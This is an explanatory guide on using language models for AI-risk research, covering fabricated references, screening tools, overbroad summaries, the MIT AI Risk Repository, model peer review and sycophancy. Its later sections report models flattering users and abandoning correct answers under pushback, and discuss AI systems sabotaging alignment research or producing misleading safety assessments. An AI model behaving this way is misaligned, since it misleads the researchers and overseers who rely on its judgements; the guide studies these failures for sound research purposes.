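The estimate for 2025 is 146,932 fabricated references in these four collections, assuming the trends continued to December. Most affected papers had only a few. Rates were higher in papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports the explanation that language models caused the rise.

Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their rates differ by a factor of about 20. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% is about one reference in 370. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. With about 39 references checked per paper, that is roughly one reference in 7,700.

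The PubMed identifier probably explains much of the difference. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed record, so most fabricated references presumably have no identifier, and the *Lancet* audit would have excluded them. Practical Neurology adds that the audit included an estimate of how many flagged references were truly fabricated, but not of how many fabricated references the software missed. The *Lancet* figure is therefore best treated as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues included references without identifiers, but their estimate relies on ordinary matching errors staying as common as they were before ChatGPT. If authors have started citing more sources that databases don't cover, some of the rise is not due to fabrication.

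Peer review catches few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication and found that 85% of the fabricated references were still in the published papers. In Xu and colleagues' survey of researchers, 77% of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly.

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, clarified that authors face a one-year ban from arXiv if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. The examples 404 Media quotes from his statement include fabricated references and a chatbot's leftover comments to the user. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept a paper before the author can post it on arXiv. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's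 *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate that, before this announcement, arXiv's moderators missed 79% of the non-existent references in submissions.

### When a model finds nothing

A claim that no paper exists is harder to check than a reference because there is nothing to look up. In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen based part of an argument on such a claim in *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*, a post on Marginal Revolution. He asked GPT-4 to answer as a leading scientific expert and name the leading attempt to publish a canonical paper on AGI risk in a leading refereed science journal. The paper had to contain a formal model or calibration and work towards the conclusion that the risk is fairly high.

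GPT-4 replied that no single paper could be called canonical. It suggested a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but noted that the report had no formal calibration and the book was not a refereed article. Cowen thought this answer was close to "nothing, there is no such paper". He asked readers what they would infer from the absence, and urged people worried about AGI to write and publish the paper. He also said that the absence didn't make their claims wrong.

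GPT-4 answered without searching for anything, and Cowen read more into its answer than was there. The answer was that no paper was canonical, but several refereed papers containing models could still have existed. GPT-4's training text mostly ended in September 2021, so it would have missed most papers from the next year and a half. The part of the answer Cowen printed also omits Carlsmith's 2021 report. That report was not a journal article, but it gave six explicit probabilities, which made it closer to what Cowen wanted than either of GPT-4's suggestions.

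How much an empty answer should change someone's mind depends on how likely the model was to name the paper if it existed. Call that probability d, and let p be the probability, before asking, that the paper exists. After an empty answer, the probability that it exists is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If p is 0.5, the probability falls only to 0.41 when d is 0.3, but to 0.05 when d is 0.95. Niimi's results suggest that d is high for famous papers and low for obscure ones. So Cowen's inference was reasonable for a canonical paper from before the cutoff, but weak for a refereed paper that few people had noticed.

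Cowen also pointed out that GPT models tend to invent references instead of denying that they exist. This tendency doesn't make a denial more convincing, because a model that can't recall a paper is in the same position whether or not the paper exists. The tendency makes a denial less likely by the same factor in both cases, so it cancels out of the formula.

He had better evidence that didn't depend on GPT-4's memory. He had asked many people who ought to know and got no concrete answer, and he had looked at several candidate papers and rejected them. This wasn't a systematic search, though. A systematic search names the databases, search terms, date and rules for including a paper, so someone else can repeat it and find what it missed.

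### A checking procedure

The following steps put the cheap checks first and leave most of the time for reading.

1. Use a tool that retrieves documents, and have it supply the passage behind each claim. Treat any reference that comes without a passage as a suggestion to look up.
2. Search for each title on the publisher's website or in a database such as Crossref or OpenAlex, and compare the authors and year. Free software can do this for a whole list. Don't rely on the link alone. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found that among GPT-4o's references to real journal articles, 36% of the DOIs (permanent identifiers for papers) were wrong.
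3. Find the paper itself, not just a record of other people citing it. Xu and colleagues found one invalid reference in 16 conference papers, and Google Scholar credited it with 220 citations.
4. Open the paper and read the passage in context. Check that it supports the claim at full strength, and that the result is the paper's own. If it comes from an earlier work, go to that work. Check for a retraction too.
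5. Repeat the search with the terms that other fields use. Then follow the best papers' reference lists back to earlier work, and look for later papers that cite them.
6. Before writing that no paper exists, test the search on relevant papers that you already know. If it finds only six out of ten, d is about 0.6, and an empty result lowers a probability of 50% only to 29%. Report the databases, terms and date, and write that the search found no such paper.

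## Screening, summarising and comparing papers

Most of the papers a broad search returns are usually irrelevant. Someone has to choose which ones to read, summarise each of those, and work out what they show together. Language models can do all of this quickly. Fabricated references are less of a risk once the papers have been collected, but a model can still wrongly exclude a relevant paper or misstate the paper's claims.

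### Deciding which papers to read

Suppose a search on whether competition shortens safety testing returns 2,000 abstracts, and 50 of them are relevant. Researchers judge a screening tool by two rates:

sensitivity = relevant papers kept / all relevant papers

specificity = irrelevant papers rejected / all irrelevant papers

If a tool screens 2,000 abstracts, 50 of them relevant, and correctly classifies 90% of the relevant ones and 90% of the irrelevant ones, it keeps 45 relevant papers and misses five. It also keeps 195 of the 1,950 irrelevant papers. A person then has 240 abstracts to check instead of 2,000, but fewer than one in five of the 240 is relevant. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a tool, because a program that rejected every abstract would be right 97.5% of the time.

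A reader can usually dismiss an irrelevant paper in a minute, but may never learn about a relevant one that the screening missed. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (2025) therefore recommends prioritising sensitivity and tolerating some false alarms. The small models in that study kept every relevant paper, along with many irrelevant ones.

Other models have missed some relevant papers. *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews*, also from 2025, tested four models on screening papers for five clinical questions and compared the results with the papers that human reviewers finally included. The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to the 2,000 abstracts.

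| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Relevant papers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 97% | 8 | 59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 93% | 6 | 137 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 85% | 3 | 293 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 80% | 3 | 390 |

GPT-4o looks like the best choice for producing a short reading list, but the worst when every relevant paper must be found. This ranking is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's sensitivity runs from 67% to 94%.

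The wording of the prompt also affects screening results. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (2026) reports a test of 515 prompts on open models, using four reviews published after the models' training cutoffs. Average sensitivity was 84%, but average specificity was only 37%, which would mean wrongly flagging more than 1,200 of the 2,000 abstracts. Including the review's selection criteria in the prompt improved F1, the measure that balances precision against sensitivity. But the prompts with the best F1 scores had a sensitivity of only 72%, so they would have missed 14 of the 50 relevant papers. F1 is therefore a poor basis for choosing a screening prompt when the main concern is missing papers.

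Researchers got better results when they first refined their prompts for sensitivity. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026) covers five reviews. In these, Llama 3.1 found 90% to 100% of the eligible studies from titles and abstracts and cut the screening work by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 saved more work but found only 77% to 89% of the eligible studies. Most of the models in these studies are from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

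Medical reviews have unusually clear inclusion criteria, such as whether a paper reports a randomised trial of a named drug. Whether a document "discusses AI risk" is harder to decide. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues looked for such documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. A language model recommended which of 13,999 search results to include, and it agreed with 80% of a sample of 86 human decisions. That figure doesn't measure how many relevant documents the model would have missed. The researchers accepted this level of agreement because a person made every final decision, reading the recommended documents in full and scanning the rejected ones for mistakes.

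### Summaries that claim more than the paper

After screening, a model can summarise each paper, but it may leave out details that limit the finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested this on 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

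The researchers looked for three ways a summary could broaden a paper's result. It could replace a statement about the people studied with one about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", change the past tense to the present, or turn a description into a recommendation. They judged only whether the summaries went further than the original papers, not whether the papers' own claims were justified.

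One abstract concluded that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide, at either of two strengths, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were also taking metformin or basal insulin. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as an "effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses and the 26-week period, and it added a claim about safety that was not in the abstract's conclusion.

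Asking for accuracy usually increased the number of summaries that contained at least one of the broad forms. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts did. Twenty of the original abstracts did.

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
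| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Across the models, asking for summaries without inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may prompt it, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they haven't tested this. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds by 76%. Claude models stayed closest to the originals, with no statistically significant differences between their summaries and the abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet still produced 40 broad summaries out of 100.

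The full articles also had human-written summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts write for other doctors. These were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human ones, which is easy to misread as "five times as many". If 30% of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, about 68% of the models' summaries would have, a little over twice as many. Press officers and journalists might have done worse than the Journal Watch experts.

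The test counts forms of words, so it treats some harmless changes as errors. In one example, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer but kept the patients and the comparison. The true rate of seriously misleading summaries must therefore be lower than the table suggests. The models tested are from early 2025 or before, but the newer ones mostly did worse than the older ones, so there is no reason to assume that later models have solved the problem.

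A different check gave a better result. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, had GPT-4o summarise each negative impact of AI described in news articles in one sentence. They compared 50 articles with their sets of summaries and found that 48 sets captured the impacts in their specific context. Of the other two, one missed some impacts and one included a harm that the article hadn't linked directly to an AI system. But they checked for missing or wrong impacts, not for changes of tense or scope.

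### How small changes add up

An invented finding shows how a summary can drift without containing an obvious falsehood.

| Change | Sentence | What a reader may now believe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Among 40 safety testers at three AI companies, those who reported strong competition had spent fewer days on their last test, which may reflect pressure to release early. | Something about 40 people and one round of tests |
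| Sample dropped | Safety testers who reported strong competition had spent fewer days on their last test, which may reflect pressure to release early. | The result covers testers in general |
| Present tense | Safety testers who report strong competition spend fewer days on tests, which may reflect pressure to release early. | This is how the industry works |
| Hedge dropped | Competitive pressure makes safety testers spend fewer days on tests. | Researchers have established a cause |

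Each sentence is shorter or simpler than the one before, and an editor might approve every change. Together, the changes turn a claim that would justify a larger survey into one that would justify an arrow in a causal diagram.

Telling a model to summarise a paper accurately doesn't tell it which details to keep. It is probably safer to have the model fill in separate fields for the sample, the dates, the measurement, the result and the paper's stated caveats, with a quotation for each. A reader can spot an empty field much more easily than a phrase missing from a paragraph.

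### How people built the MIT AI Risk Repository

Combining papers requires deciding which statements describe the same thing. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that merges published classifications of AI risk, is a good case to study because its makers documented those decisions in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024).

The AI Risk Repository drew on a search of Scopus, an index of academic papers, and seven preprint sites. The search and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 records. Two people screened titles and abstracts using ASReview, software that learns from each human decision and puts the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after 7,945 records, leaving 9,343 unread.

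As a useful safeguard, the reviewers would not stop screening until four important papers, chosen in advance, had all appeared. One was missing because a fault had put it several thousand places further down the list. When they switched to a different machine-learning model, it appeared within the first two records.

The search supplied only 21 of the 43 documents in the first version. Another 13 came from following references and citations, and nine came from experts. Screening rates don't account for papers the search missed.

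The team then copied each risk in the source's own terms, with a page number. By March 2025 the database held 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a version with more than 1,700 risks.

To sort the risks, the researchers took an existing taxonomy, tried it on a sample, and changed it wherever a risk didn't fit. They soon found that one taxonomy wouldn't do, because some papers classify risks by how they arise and others by the harm they cause. They therefore built two:

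- The causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. It grew out of a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.
- The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation, divided into 24 subdomains. It started from a later version of the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which had no place for many failures of AI systems themselves, security weaknesses or competition between developers.

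Software ranked the abstracts, but people chose the categories and did the coding. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could belong under misinformation or malicious use, and the coders had to pick one. They discarded 87 entries that didn't meet their definition of a risk. They also followed each paper's wording, so they could code a risk described with a phrase like "the model generates" as caused by the AI system even if the authors would blame its developers. The coders attributed 41% of the risks in the database to AI and 39% to people, but this split partly reflects how authors write. One person extracted each risk and one person coded it, so nobody measured how often a second coder would have disagreed.

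### Models on the same coding task

Researchers have since given language models the Repository's categories and compared the models' choices with those of people. Allaham and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 300 harms from the news into the seven domains. Its average F1 score was 0.90 out of 1. Its lowest was 0.76, for human-computer interaction, which covers problems such as relying too much on AI.

The 24 subdomains are harder. Saeri and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to identify which of these risks companies acknowledged in 7,085 passages from their documents, and had people independently code a random sample of 500. Chance-corrected agreement on whether a passage acknowledged any risk was 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a person, and 0.43 to 0.72 between two people.

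For the particular risks, the researchers divided the number of labels that two coders shared by the number that either used. If one coder chose fraud and privacy and the other chose only fraud, the score would be 0.5. Scores between the model and a person averaged 0.51 to 0.76, and scores between two people averaged 0.48 to 0.64. On this task, then, GPT-5.2 was about as good as another trained coder. People still reviewed its labels before deciding whether each company had acknowledged each risk.

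In a smaller test for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight models classified ten reported incidents. On the Repository's domains, most models agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other, and on its causal categories all the models exceeded that level. But when assigning risk levels under the European Union's AI Act, four of the eight agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where they had disagreed with the experts, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the level of agreement between the experts on every classification. That result is probably too favourable, because the clarifications addressed errors on the same ten incidents.

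### One word with two meanings

A model can apply a category consistently and still misinterpret it. In the Repository, "governance failure" means that rules and oversight don't keep up with AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* used a model to code a large collection of laws, standards and similar documents, and governance failure ranked among the most covered risks. The team set that finding aside because the model hadn't interpreted the term well enough. The team also warns that the model tends to overstate coverage when a document contains governance-related language, as most laws do.

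"Alignment" causes a similar problem among the Repository's own sources. Two surveys have the word in their titles, but the one by Ji and colleagues is mostly about the goals an AI system pursues, while the one by Liu and colleagues is mostly about whether a chatbot's output is acceptable. Slattery and colleagues found three of the 24 subdomains in Ji's survey, including AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes. They found 12 in Liu's, including discrimination, toxic content, privacy and fraud, but not AI systems pursuing their own goals. Only one subdomain, lack of capability or robustness, appears in both.

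If one survey covers toxic content and another covers AI systems with the wrong goals, a model could truthfully write that both find problems with current alignment methods. A reader would take this as two teams confirming one conclusion, even though progress on toxic content might do nothing about an AI system with the wrong goals.

"Risk" is even less settled. Only eight of the 65 documents define it explicitly. Most of those eight combine probability with severity, but one multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability. One paper might call the theft of an AI model a high risk because it would be disastrous, though unlikely, while another might call it a high risk because it happens often and does modest damage. A summary saying that both papers rate the risk as high would be accurate, but it would omit that the first supports preparing for a rare disaster and the second supports routine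 security.

A model that summarises several papers in one paragraph will tend to describe them all in the same vocabulary, because writers learn to use one term for one thing. This can hide differences in how the papers define their terms. Before asking for a synthesis, it helps to have the model quote each paper's definition of the main terms and mark the papers that give none. The user can then decide which papers are comparable.

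### Counting one source twice

A synthesis can also make evidence look stronger by counting it more than once, which is easy to do with news. Allaham and colleagues collected 2,724 articles about 529 incidents from the AI Incident Database, roughly five per incident. To avoid counting the same event repeatedly, *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents, matches news reports to events before classifying them.

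Company documents have the same problem. Saeri and colleagues had a reviewer look at all of a company's records together, and the reviewer found identical annual reports at different web addresses and old versions that newer ones had replaced. A model that judges each document separately can't detect either.

Academic papers overlap less visibly. The Repository includes three related papers by Weidinger and colleagues as separate documents. At least 27 of its 65 documents are reviews of earlier work, so the same idea can enter through several of them. The December 2025 version added the list of harms by Li and colleagues, who had started from existing taxonomies. This overlap matters little in a catalogue of who has proposed what, but it can mislead anyone who treats the number of entries as a measure of importance. Competition between developers accounts for only 1% of the Repository's risks,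 yet the experts in the Delphi study of AI risks judged it one of the most severe.

Double counting and broad summaries reinforce each other, as the invented survey of 40 testers shows. Suppose a review cites the survey, and a policy report cites the review. A model given all three documents may write that three sources link competition to shorter testing. If the review omits the sample and the report omits the hedge, the three statements will look so different that neither a search for duplicates nor a quick reading will connect them. Someone has to trace each claim to the study that produced it and keep one row per study in the evidence table, which in this case would have a single row with a sample of 40.

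## Asking a model to criticise an idea

An argument can be bad even when it rests on a careful table of evidence. Before showing an argument to colleagues, a researcher can ask a language model what is wrong with it. The answer comes quickly, but it may include mistaken objections, miss the serious one, or flatter the researcher.

### What to ask for

A user can ask a model to brainstorm a list of objections to a claim, such as the claim that competition between AI companies shortens safety testing. One objection might be that companies also compete on reliability, so a rival could make them test for longer. The user can also ask for the strongest opposing case, as a single connected argument instead of a list. Someone who holds the opposing view is the best judge of that argument, because they can say whether it's the one they would make.

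Counterexamples work best against sweeping claims. One company that lengthened its tests after a rival appeared would refute "competition always shortens testing", but would hardly affect "competition usually shortens testing". The user still has to check that the company actually did this. Finally, a model can review a whole draft and comment on its evidence, structure and clarity.

Asking a model "What do you think of this?" tends to produce a general answer. It helps to ask something narrower, for example by numbering the idea's premises and asking which is weakest.

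### A worked example

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, asks whether AI systems could take over the work of making AI safe. He separates empirical research, which people can test with experiments, from conceptual research, which they can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. One of his arguments, in simplified form, is:

1. People have relatively good prospects of automating empirical alignment research at the level of top human experts, because experiments help to show which work is good.
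2. A large amount of automated empirical research would greatly improve the methods people use to evaluate conceptual research by AI systems.
3. So automating empirical research would help people automate conceptual research too.

The user gives the model these steps and asks for the weakest premise, the best objections to it, and the evidence that would settle each objection. Suppose the model picks premise 2 and returns four objections. The objections below are invented, but the first three results come from the essay and the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where Carlsmith answered readers.

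| Objection | Result of checking |
|---|---|
| Philosophy and forecasting lack answers to test against, so methods that work elsewhere may fail there | Known. Carlsmith raises it himself and suggests partial remedies, such as forecasting events after a model's training cutoff |
| Experiments also require conceptual thinking, so they aren't really empirical research in his sense | Mistaken. He defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it, not by the thinking it takes |
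| He overlooks AI systems that deliberately sabotage the research | Mistaken. He openly sets this aside for part of the argument, and calls preventing it especially important |
| With thousands of automated experiments, many useless methods will seem to work by chance | Possibly new, if a search of the essay and the discussion finds nothing like it |

To test the last objection, suppose AI systems try 1,000 ways of evaluating research, of which ten work. If each test passes 80% of the good methods and 5% of the useless ones, eight good methods and about 50 useless ones will pass, so most of the apparent successes would be false. But repeating the test on those 58 would leave about six good methods and two or three useless ones. The objection therefore calls for an extra step but does not refute the premise. It's also "new" only as applied to Carlsmith's argument, since statisticians have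 long known about the general problem.

A correct objection may still not matter much. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), experts rated 951 critiques of short arguments on subjects including AI safety. They scored how central the disputed point was, how successfully the critique attacked it, and whether the critique's claims were correct. One critique argued that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, still makes voters think strategically. Four raters gave it at least 0.96 out of 1 for correctness but no more than 0.35 overall, probably because it weakened only one of several points in favour of approval voting.

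### GPT-4 and human peer reviewers

The best-known early test of model criticism is *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 reviewed 3,096 papers from *Nature* and related journals and 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Software then matched its comments with those of the human reviewers.

| Overlap in comments | *Nature* journals | ICLR |
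|---|---|---|
| Between GPT-4 and one human reviewer | 30.9% | 39.2% |
| Between two human reviewers | 28.6% | 35.3% |
| Between GPT-4 and at least one of a paper's reviewers | 57.6% | 77.2% |
| Between one human reviewer and GPT-4's comments on a different paper | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The last row shows that at least some of GPT-4's comments were specific to the paper it was reviewing. Its comments matched a reviewer's about as often as another reviewer's did, but this is a low standard because reviewers often disagree. GPT-4 also missed about two thirds of the points that three or more reviewers of a *Nature*-family paper had raised. Overlap measures agreement, so it can't show whether a comment was right.

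GPT-4's feedback had a different focus from the reviewers'. It was about 11 times less likely than the reviewers to comment on novelty, and seven times more likely to discuss the implications of the research. GPT-4 often suggested trying more datasets, while the reviewers more often asked for ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see what that part contributes.

Liang and colleagues also asked 308 researchers to rate GPT-4's comments on their own papers, and 57.4% found them helpful or very helpful. According to the study's summary, 82.4% found them more beneficial than feedback from at least some human reviewers, but about half of that group had chosen the answer "less helpful than many" human reviews but more helpful than some. The participants had volunteered, so they may have liked such tools more than most researchers do. On the other hand, GPT-4 saw only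 about the first 6,500 tokens of each paper and no graphs, while newer models can easily handle longer texts and graphs.

### Newer reviewers find more errors but rank them badly

In late 2025 AAAI, a large AI conference, gave every paper that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in under a day for less than $1 each. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate steps. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

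Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on errors that a language model had planted in published papers. The table compares how many of the 783 errors the system found with how many the same kind of model found using a single prompt.

| Planted error in | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story (how the paper defines its problem) | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
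| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

This is good evidence for asking separate questions instead of one general request for a review. But the full system still missed more than a third of the errors, and more than half of those about significance. The test counted only planted errors, so reporting many errors that didn't exist would not have lowered a system's score.

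In a voluntary survey, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The largest difference was for finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers did, perhaps partly because an AI review couldn't recommend rejecting their paper. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47% said the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed something a person would probably have caught.

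*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with priorities. Agents were given the research questions of two unpublished papers, and researchers who had worked on those papers reviewed the results. The agents could also get AI reviews of their drafts. These reviews included many of the researchers' main criticisms, such as that the agents had hand-picked their examples, but mixed them with many minor points, and the agents treated all of them as about equally important. The agents responded to basic objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, even though they needed to change the research.

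One AI reviewer, used only by the agents, never recommended acceptance. The experts also rejected both papers, but this agreement doesn't show that the reviewer had good judgement because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. Another tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. People who ask several models for criticism could easily make the same mistake.

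### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It's especially harmful when a user asks for criticism, because they usually hope to hear that their argument is sound.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They asked the assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, sometimes adding a sentence such as "I wrote the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". Comments on the same text were more positive when the user said they had written it or liked it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. The assistants also backed down when challenged. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

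Preference training can produce this behaviour. It follows training on example answers, as it did for InstructGPT. A second model, called the preference model, learns from people's comparisons of answers, and the developer then trains the language model to get high scores from it. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 of these comparisons. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though people also tended to prefer truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

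Even a small preference for agreeable answers can have a large effect on a model trained to satisfy it. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time. A preference model that learns this will score the agreeable answer slightly higher every time, and a language model trained hard enough on those scores may then agree almost always. In practice, other features also affect the scores. When Sharma and colleagues selected answers more strongly with Claude 2's preference model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

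Companies can also cause sycophancy through instructions that users may never see. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), researchers told an assistant to avoid direct disagreement and not to put factual accuracy above affirming the user.

### Two behaviours with different origins

Preference training isn't the whole explanation. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. They measured how far a suggested answer moved a model, separately from how firmly it had held its own answer:

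lead = ln(probability of its own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 70% and a wrong one 10%. After the user suggests the wrong answer, these change to 50% and 30%. The right answer's lead, measured as the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities, has fallen by 1.44, from 1.95 to 0.51, but the model still gives the right answer. A second model that started at 45% and 30% had a lead of only 0.41, so the same fall would change its answer. Counting only changed answers would make the second model look more sycophantic, although the suggestion influenced both equally.

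Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source, so using a base model, as cyborgism recommends, doesn't avoid this deference. However, base models mostly kept their answers when the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, while every version with further training gave way more often than its base model. When the objection named an alternative, most of the trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as weakly held ones, which suggests that they were complying with the user rather than weighing evidence.

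Yao and colleagues cite another study in which small base models gave in about half the time, so the origin of this behaviour isn't settled. Their own results also can't show how often a leading model of late 2026 flatters an essay's author. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that studies of sycophancy had not measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

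### A test with three labels

A user can adapt the experiment by Sharma and colleagues to check a particular model on a particular argument.

1. Remove names and other clues from the argument. Turn off the model's memory of earlier conversations and any personal instructions.
2. Make three versions that differ in one sentence: "I wrote this argument", "A rival of mine wrote this argument", and no sentence at all.
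3. Ask the same questions each time. For instance, ask for a score out of ten for how well the premises support the conclusion, and for the most serious flaw.
4. Run each version at least ten times, starting a new conversation every time.
5. Compare the average scores, then compare the flaws.

Each version of the prompt needs several runs because scores vary even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose the scores for each version have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and the averages are 7.4 for "I wrote", 6.5 with no label and 5.6 for "a rival". With one run of each version, the difference between two scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so a gap of 1.8 would be weak evidence that the label matters. With ten runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between averages would fall to about 0.4, and the same gap would be strong evidence.

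The rival should have the same credentials as the user, since a model may give more weight to an expert. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compares first-person and third-person opinions using closely matched descriptions, such as "I" and "a novice" who have both just begun to study statistics. There is some reason to expect a model to treat the user and the rival differently even when their credentials match, since *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that opinions in the first person produce more sycophancy than those in the third person, whatever expertise the user claims.

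The flaws a model identifies matter more than its tone. If it names the same serious flaw in all three versions but puts it more gently to the supposed author, the criticism is still useful. It's a bigger problem if the model doesn't mention the flaw when responding to the "I wrote" version. The unlabelled version isn't entirely neutral, because the model may assume that the user wrote the argument.

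Equal scores don't show that the criticism is right, since a model can make the same mistake under every label. To help test this, the user can plant a known error in the argument and see whether the model finds it. The user can also reply to a correct objection with "I don't think that's right", without giving a reason, and see whether the model drops the objection.

### When nothing can settle the argument

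Whoever plants an error knows what the model should find, but many questions about AI risk have no known answer. A proof checker may be able to settle a model's objection to a mathematical proof, but people have to judge an objection to a plan for controlling AI systems that don't exist yet.

Carlsmith worries most about automating this kind of research. People disagree widely and persistently about philosophy, politics and the future, which suggests that they don't judge such work very well. Developers could then reward an AI system for arguments that appeal to their own biases. In most research a failed experiment wastes time, but a flawed argument that an AI system is safe could lead to a disaster before anyone can try again.

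Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic, arguing in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI systems could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive. One reason is that researchers can't put an advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to measure substitutes, such as honesty. The paper treats choosing these measures as a task with no clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If so, asking more people to check the work won't remove the errors they all tend to make.

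Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Their evidence includes the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped to lead and Bommasani co-wrote. Its agents did all the engineering but made little progress on either research question. The study supports the general claim, but it covers only two papers, both about experiments, so it is indirect evidence about purely conceptual work.

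Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that people can often judge an argument without knowing the final answer, especially when they compare it with existing arguments. For instance, philosophers haven't agreed on the correct theory of ethics, but people on both sides often agree that an objection is important.

One of their examples supports this view but also shows a model failing. The argument tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore he ought to. A mistaken critique says that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what she believes. Three experts scored the strength of this critique between 0 and 0.1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts all gave full marks to a better critique, which located the hidden moral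 claim in the premise that all her beliefs are true.

This was one of Opus 4's worst mistakes. More capable models generally did better on the dataset, but having models reason at length didn't usually help. The scores depend heavily on Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques.

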